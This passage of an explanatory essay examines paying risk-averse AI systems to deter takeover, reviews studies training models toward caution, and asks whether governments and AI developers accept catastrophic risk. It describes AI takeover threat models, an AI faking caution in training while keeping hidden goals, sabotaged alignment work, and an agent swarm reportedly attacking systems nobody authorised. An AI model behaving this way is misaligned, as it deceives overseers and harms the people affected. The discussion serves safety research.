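An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At an α of 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft only 0.09. But if α is above about 0.07, even $10 gives the AI more than half of its maximum possible utility, so it steals. The useful range of α is still wide, which matters because nobody can yet set an AI's preferences precisely.

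CARA has an advantage over other forms of risk aversion because the AI does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. Consider an agent with square-root utility choosing between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. It takes the $40 if it has no savings, but gambles if it already has $1,000. A CARA agent with an α of 0.01 takes the $40 in both cases, because adding the same sum to every outcome does not change how it ranks its options. Trainers can therefore work out which option the AI should choose without knowing how much it thinks it owns.

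Thornley and MacAskill accept that it looks unwise to turn down an even chance of the universe for a slightly better chance of $394, but they see nothing that would push a clever AI with such preferences to change them. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so no series of trades can trick it into a certain loss. And while some risk-averse agents would refuse a gamble once but accept a thousand independent copies of it, a CARA agent that refuses it once also refuses the thousand. This is a good argument that the preferences are stable under reflection, but not a guarantee, since an AI might abandon them for reasons other than inconsistency.

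### What if the AI expects to win?

No promised payment will deter an AI that thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the promise is to be kept. An AI with a 99% chance of winning would settle for $471 if it thought the promise was 99.9% likely to be kept, but it would rebel if it put that likelihood at 98%. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs may be beyond the reach of any deal. They hope deals will work with the weaker AIs that come first, including the same AIs earlier in training. Such an AI would have to consider that its training might fail, that monitors might be watching, or that an apparent chance to take over might be a test.

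Developers could pay these weaker AIs to admit that they are misaligned, find security flaws and help align their successors. This plan works only if the weaker AIs make enough progress before the stronger ones arrive.

Critics say that risk aversion might only postpone a rebellion. A commenter named Ryan, whose objection another reader reposted under Forethought's summary of the essay, thinks cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept deals, until AIs take over later. He suggests that people might even prefer risk-seeking AIs, because one could attempt a takeover when it was very unlikely to succeed, and the failure would give everyone clear evidence of the danger.

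Thornley replies that people would have to run a real risk to get that evidence. Using another writer's illustrative numbers, he says an AI would need more than a 1% chance of success before it tried. The evidence would probably be convincing only if the attempt got far, and people might still dismiss it as one company's mistake. He would rather get the evidence by giving an AI a little money to spend freely and seeing whether it buys paperclips. Forethought gave a similar answer to a newsletter reader who feared that risk aversion would prevent such warning shots.

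Thornley is right that buying a confession is safer than provoking an attack. But Ryan thinks a deal would give less clear evidence than a failed takeover, and this seems likely. A government could more easily ignore an AI that spent $400 on paperclips in a laboratory than one that had tried to seize a datacentre.

The length of time that payments would delay a rebellion depends on how the AI's strength grows compared with its trust that it will be paid. An AI that was certain of receiving a wage with a present value of $800 would have a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. If it were only 90% sure of being paid, a chance slightly above 90% would be enough. Developers who broke a few promises could therefore lead the AI to rebel sooner, however much they offered to pay.

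### Could somebody else buy the AI?

An AI that works for $394 might also work for a hostile government or another misaligned AI. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a high offer cannot make up for low credibility. If the AI sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay $394 and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay, it keeps working for its developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe. The AI would also worry that the outsider's offer was a test.

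By the same arithmetic, if the AI trusted an outsider more than the developers, an outsider with 60% credibility could win it over with a few hundred dollars. Developers have some advantages, since they can make public commitments and show a record of paying. But they also control almost everything the AI sees, which gives it a reason to doubt that record. Every fake offer they use as a test also makes real offers less believable. Thornley and MacAskill suggest reserving certain channels for messages that are always honest and setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay.

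Threats may work better than bribes on a well-paid AI of this kind, because it has almost nothing to gain from more money but nearly everything to lose if its wealth is taken away. An outsider who could credibly threaten that wealth would have real power over the AI. The developers could make the same threat, usually more credibly because they pay its wages, but that would make the arrangement less friendly than it first appears.

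### Could fear make the AI dangerous?

A risk-averse AI cares a great deal about avoiding what its own goals count as disasters, so it might try to take over to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that likes blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20% chance of 2,000 red ones appearing. A successful rebellion would prevent this, and the AI has a 50% chance of success, so rebelling lowers the risk to 10%.

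If the AI cooperates, the risk of disaster stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of being able to spend $394 on blue paperclips. The chance of a disaster without that compensation is therefore only 9.8%. The AI still cooperates because it values the compensation so much.

The reply is weaker if obeying an instruction would cause the danger. If the AI is 90% sure that it could still collect and spend its pay in a disaster, it will follow instructions that raise the risk up to about tenfold. But an instruction could raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, and the AI might then refuse. If its only goal were human welfare, it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of a hellish future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with pursuing welfare unconstrained. They think it fits better with an AI that aims to follow instructions within set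 limits.

### Paying for work that nobody can check

Employers already get useful work from risk-averse people. Most hedge fund traders, for example, are cautious with their own money, so funds design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. Incentives like these are harder to design for AI alignment research, because people may be unable to tell good work from bad. A misaligned AI could hand over a plan that looked sound but helped it take over later, and still be paid.

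One remedy is to pay the AI after people have learned to judge its work. Suppose good work would remove any chance of a successful rebellion and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will keep their promise. They would need to offer about $633 in five years, which is worth $394 today. They could also examine a sample of the work in depth or have a different AI argue against it. A linear AI would risk exposure because it would gain so much from a successful rebellion, but a CARA agent would gain much less.

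These methods work only if good work is the AI's most reliable way to get a reward. Suppose bad work has a 30% chance of fooling the reviewers into paying and a separate 25% chance of leading to a successful rebellion. Cheating then gives the AI a 55% chance of a good outcome, so good work must give it a higher chance of being paid. Payment can replace goodwill, but reviewers must still be able to tell good work from bad. If they could not do so even years later, a risk-averse AI would have no reason to do the work well.

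### Can training at low stakes work at high ones?

All these replies depend on developers being able to make an AI risk-averse. Developers could describe risk aversion in the documents they use to shape an AI's character, or train the AI on hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill also propose running gambles with real money and letting the AI keep its winnings.

In their most ambitious proposal, developers would pay an AI during ordinary training so that each point of reward adds the same utility. With an α of 0.01 and 0.1 units of utility per point, the AI would earn $10.54 for the first point, $11.78 for the second and $13.35 for the third. An AI that learned to maximise its reward would then also learn to behave like a CARA agent. The method needs tasks with more than two possible rewards, because with only two, every AI tries to raise its chance of the better one.

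Developers can't safely train an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over the universe and correcting it if it chooses wrongly. They have to train it on small gambles and hope it stays cautious when the prize is enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution carries over in this way in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Because no economy could contain such sums, they told the model to treat them as representing correspondingly large amounts of resources.

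Each test question has a "Cooperate" option, which is best for an agent with an α of 0.01, and a "Rebel" option, which is best for a risk-neutral agent. Dhoot and colleagues give a medium-stakes example from the same benchmark, in which the model has $70,000 in the bank. The first option gives an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the second gives a 78% chance of winning $890,000. With either option, the model loses everything if it doesn't win. The second option gains about $679,000 on average and the first about $14,000, but a CARA agent should choose the first because its chance of ruin is 14% rather than 22%.

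Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of making the model more cautious. The table shows how often it cooperated when the stakes were astronomical.

| Method | What it involves | Rate of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original model | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but with 300 questions that have two or three equally good answers | about 70% |
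| Direct preference optimisation | Learning from 600 pairs to prefer the cautious answer to the risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. The caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time, human lives and a user's money, and it did not significantly lower scores on a test of general knowledge. A separate model they trained to grade answers rated cautious reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons, although recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

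A rise from 2% to 70% over such a huge range is impressive, but 70% is still far too low for a safeguard. If an AI had a 30% chance of rebelling at each opportunity, independently of the others, it would have a 66% chance of rebelling at least once in three opportunities. Even at 0.1%, it would probably rebel at least once in a thousand opportunities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trait does not yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

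The models may have learned the format of the questions as well as the preference. Dhoot and colleagues tested this by changing the format, for example by hiding the decision in a longer piece of work or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". In these tests, two newer Qwen models trained with the three methods from the table made the cautious choice only 46% to 57% of the time. When the researchers replaced the list of options with a budget to divide, models trained with these methods often bet all of it.

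Dhoot and colleagues had more success by training a model's character. They wrote a first-person description, with statements such as "I am risk-averse", and showed it to one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, which was not shown the description, to respond as the first did. The training used 960 open-ended situations and none of the benchmark's numerical menus. On the two Qwen models, the best versions made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time in the changed formats. But on two Gemma models from Google, the older methods did as well or better.

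The training also had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a calibration test. Too much caution would matter in practice because it might lead an AI to steal $10 instead of working for $394.

Without such training, leading models are mostly moving the other way, as the gambles with tokens showed. Mikaelson and colleagues add that Claude Opus 5.5 is even more averse to risk than Opus 5, but very often refuses to choose. They worry that the best models may be heading for extremes of stubborn neutrality or too many refusals. Neither would suit Thornley and MacAskill's plan, which needs an AI that will still take a good bet.

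An AI might also pretend to be cautious. If it already had long-term goals and understood that it was in training, it could give the answers its trainers wanted while keeping its linear values to act on later. Thornley and MacAskill hope that an AI would become risk-averse before it was capable of this. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious. Risk aversion is also a broader target than most alignment goals, because an AI that still wanted paperclips would count as a success if it valued each additional paperclip less than the last.

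Michael Dickens, commenting on Forethought's summary, doubts that this helps with superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI any preferences at all, and that people who could make it risk-averse about paperclips could presumably stop it from wanting them. Thornley answers that the method has a better chance with AIs that are not yet superintelligent, which could then help with later ones.

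The breadth of the target is a fair reply to the second half of Dickens's objection, since it may be easier to teach an AI one simple attitude to money than everything people care about. But the experiments used small models and imaginary prizes, so they give little evidence about how a capable AI would act if it had a real chance of winning. If its caution failed then, it would still be a linear actor, and the 10 cents a day its developers offered would be far too little, because it would want more than half of the universe.

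## Do real governments and AI developers accept risk in this way?

Some of the people building advanced AI say openly that it might kill everyone. Their choice to race anyway is consistent with linear values, but also with several other motives. These motives differ mainly in what would persuade a developer to stop.

| Motive for racing | What would persuade the actor to stop |
|---|---|
| Linear values | A believable share at least as large as it expects from racing |
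| A low estimate of the risk | Evidence that the risk is high |
| Profit | A better return from something else |
| Rank | An assurance that no rival will get ahead |
| Fear of a rival | Proof that the rival has stopped |
| Distrust of deals | A deal that neither side can break |

The most telling evidence would come from an actor that refused a believable offer of a large share while admitting that the race was very dangerous. At even odds of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe, the satiable actor from the earlier tables would accept as little as 1% of the cosmos, while a linear actor would require at least 40%. An actor that refused a guaranteed 30% would look much more linear than satiable. If it also refused 45%, it would probably be overestimating its chances or wanting something other than resources.

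An actor that cared about rank might also refuse 30% if its rival got the other 70%. One way to distinguish it from a linear actor would be to offer each a tenth of the cosmos, with a twentieth going to its rival and the rest left empty. The rank-seeker should accept because it would be ahead, but the linear actor would still refuse.

Nobody has made a government or a company an offer like this. Past offers to share, such as the Baruch Plan, promised security or technology, and the recipients had good reason to doubt them, so we have to rely on less direct evidence.

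### Could the bomb burn the sky?

In July 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea and start a reaction that would consume the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, travelled to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled in his 1956 memoir that they decided nobody should make the bomb without reliable proof that it could not start such a reaction. He wrote that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

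The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, rejected this account in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and that no such probability had existed. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller mostly supports Bethe. They found that burning air would always radiate energy away faster than the reactions released it, but they wanted further work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

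Compton's limit is far below any a linear actor would normally choose. Such an actor would stop at a risk of three in a million only if stopping were worth at least 99.9997% as much as success. Yet Compton thought in 1942 that stopping might mean losing to Germany. He must have either especially dreaded extinction or valued a conquered world almost as much as a free one.

However, the physicists never had to give up the bomb to follow this principle. Compton gave his figure 14 years after the first test, and he may have remembered a limit that the project happened to satisfy. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945, and the physicists went ahead because they believed there was no danger. The episode is still evidence that people in a desperate race can regard a tiny chance of extinction as a reason to accept losing.

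### Why the United States did not attack

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and could have attacked the Soviet Union before the Soviets built their own. Several prominent people wanted to use or threaten force. In early 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy the atomic facilities of any power that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. John von Neumann, one of the founders of expected utility theory, reportedly favoured an immediate attack.

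President Truman never ordered one. In September 1950, after the Soviet test, he publicly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

This restraint fits Bostrom's suggestion that states get diminishing returns from most of what they want. The United States was already rich and secure, so it had much to lose and less to gain. The restraint also fits the moral prohibition that Truman expressed. But a state with linear returns might have held back too, because its chance of winning total control was poor. The American stockpile held only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or keep the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

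A state that valued power linearly and expected to keep 40% of the world's power in peacetime would go to war only if it thought war gave it a better than 40% chance of gaining all of it. Harmon's findings gave little reason to expect such odds. The United States also seemed to have little to lose by waiting. In mid-1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

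The monopoly therefore shows that a state can pass up a chance at dominance, but not that it would pass up a good one. It also doesn't show that states avoid great risks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. But he was trying to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and he settled for that, secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange. A state that wanted total control would have gained little from this bargain. Fear of a rival explains Kennedy's gamble much better than linear values do.

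### Are today's governments racing for everything?

Fear could have the same effect in an AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War preferred being dead to being "Red". Such officials assign a very low or negative value to the rival's victory. Even without linear values, they would race if they believed that defeat would take away most of what they care about.

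American leaders talk as if the winner in AI will take everything. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a state racing for total control would be unlikely to do, since the chips help its main rival compete. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race. Judging by China's public statements and conduct, they also doubt that it is racing to superintelligence.

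Commercial interests and disbelief explain this mixture better. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and if so they see neither the prize nor the danger that the argument for racing requires. Much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from American technology companies, which profit from looser regulation. Officials might act differently if they came to believe in the prize, so the present lack of an all-out race is weak evidence about what they would do then.

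### What developers say about the risk

Company leaders do believe in the prize, and some have given high estimates of the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25% in October 2023, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". In March 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, still gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would annihilate humanity. Even 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

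These figures are hard to compare with an acceptance threshold. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10% to 20% in August 2026, but added that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. The statements show that these leaders consider the risk serious, but they are too imprecise to show exactly how much risk a leader would accept.

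Some leaders may also understate their concerns in public. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives soften their language in the press but express fear in private. When people who find the risk unacceptable resign, the companies are left with those who think it is lower or are more willing to bear it. A sample of AI executives would therefore look tolerant of risk even if few people in the wider field were.

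Musk has come closest to saying that he would choose the gamble. In July 2026, the editor of *The Economist* asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding. He said yes, assuming that all he could do about the danger was reduce it. He thinks nobody can stop AI, so this answer does not show that he would choose the gamble over a safe option. But according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he also sometimes thinks that people should not press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely result of AI is unprecedented abundance for everyone.

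Musk acknowledged a high risk and still rejected safety, but the safe option was the world as it is, without advanced AI, and did not include a share of the cosmos. In Jones's model, an easily satisfied actor could also reject that option if it expected a much longer life from AI. Musk's stated reason is also that everyone would benefit, which is nearly the opposite of wanting total control. His words are therefore slightly better evidence of optimism than of linear values.

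In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives three main reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. The benefits he describes are mostly cures and better lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A person could want all of this without valuing resources beyond our own galaxy.

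Amodei also thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This helps explain why he builds AI despite giving a 25% chance of disaster for the world. He may think his own company's AI would be much safer than average. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) guesses that Amodei would put the risk under 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first.

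Anthropic has long given a similar reason for its existence. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Another commenter on the training delay, Roger Dearnaley, illustrates the bet by supposing an 80% chance of a good outcome if the careful company builds AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first, competing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%.

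Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would also make this bet, so making it isn't evidence of linear values. But if the company's presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers each developer's chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points, the company should leave. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. A company that profits from staying has an incentive to underestimate how much its presence raises the risk.

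### Does slowing down count against linear values?

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, he said, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Altman wanted companies to coordinate on safety without waiting for legislation. He named losing control of AI and concentrating too much power as two dangers that could derail it, according to Revell's *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026).

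These calls suggest that evidence of danger can change what developers say, as we would expect if they had been racing partly because they thought the risk was low. But a linear actor could have made the same calls. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and linear racers in the earlier models would want to reduce the risk if their odds of winning stayed the same.

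A company that slows down alone gives up more. Amodei announced such a delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

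Whether a company with linear values would delay for safety depends on how much the delay would lower its chance of winning. Suppose it has a 25% chance of winning, faces a 20% risk of catastrophe and places no value on a rival's victory. If delaying lowered its chance of winning to 24%, it would wait only if the risk fell below 16.7%. A company that cared only about whether somebody built safe AI would wait for any reduction in risk, provided its rivals were equally careful. If a company accepted a delay that greatly lowered its chance of winning and barely reduced the risk, that would therefore be good evidence that its values weren't linear.

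This delay probably set Anthropic back very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If the delay reduced the linear company's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worthwhile to the company as long as it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about a third of a point. Almost any motive could justify such a short delay, including a wish for good publicity. One sceptical reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work.

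Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Impatience for cures, distrust of China or a belief that a short delay is enough would explain his refusal better than a willingness to gamble. By Bostrom's estimate, a linear altruist who trusted an agreement to slow down should be extremely patient.

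Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that safe AI was impossible. Even a linear actor would stop then, because it would have no chance of success. We would learn more from the promise if it included the level of risk at which the company would stop.

### The charge against utilitarians

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes the most direct accusation that linear values are already influencing AI development. It says that a large fraction of the people involved lean towards total utilitarianism, and that this could lead them to accept human extinction. A utilitarian counts happiness equally in any being that can feel it. If AIs could be much happier than people and use less energy, a utilitarian might want to fill the galaxies with them, even if this harmed humanity.

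In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans permanently in control. Suppose a utilitarian at an AI company thinks this future would be only a tenth as good as one run by happy AIs. By the lone leader's rule, she should release the AIs as long as the chance that they would create nothing of value is below 90%. She would not count human extinction as a failure if the AIs flourished. The essay is right that the theory can lead to this conclusion, and a person who followed it without any other moral limits would be dangerous.

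The AI Frontiers essay has much weaker evidence that such people run AI companies. It relies heavily on personal ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. For example, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations. Marrying or living with someone in the movement is little evidence of how a person would choose between human survival and a larger future. The essay also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one man's estimate, and it covers the whole profession rather than company leaders. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

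As Bostrom argued, utilitarians should normally choose caution over speed. The danger arises when they believe waiting would permanently rule out the larger future, as in the imagined vote.

A compromise could remove much of the conflict. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have described a division in which happy AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. The human portion would contain about two million galaxies, and a utilitarian would lose almost nothing by granting it, though an AI Frontiers essay compares it to a terrarium. The essay argues more convincingly that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that a utilitarian forced to choose would probably choose the AIs.

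The companies' conduct does not clearly support the charge that they accept risk in this way. The essay says Anthropic has the strongest concentration of utilitarians, yet Anthropic called for a slowdown and delayed its own training. Musk accepts a similar risk, but he wants AI to care about humans and help them flourish, and he does not appeal to blissful AIs. Fear of rivals, hope for cures and confidence in their own companies seem enough to explain what both have done.

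AI Frontiers recommends aligning AI with Eigenism, the theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. Someone who held this view would be less likely to hand the future to AIs, and perhaps easier to satisfy with a modest share. But the view could make a race between humans worse when nobody offers a share. Someone who cares mainly about their own side has more reason to race than an impartial utilitarian, who values happy lives in a rival's future as much as in her own country's and so may lose little by letting a decent rival win.
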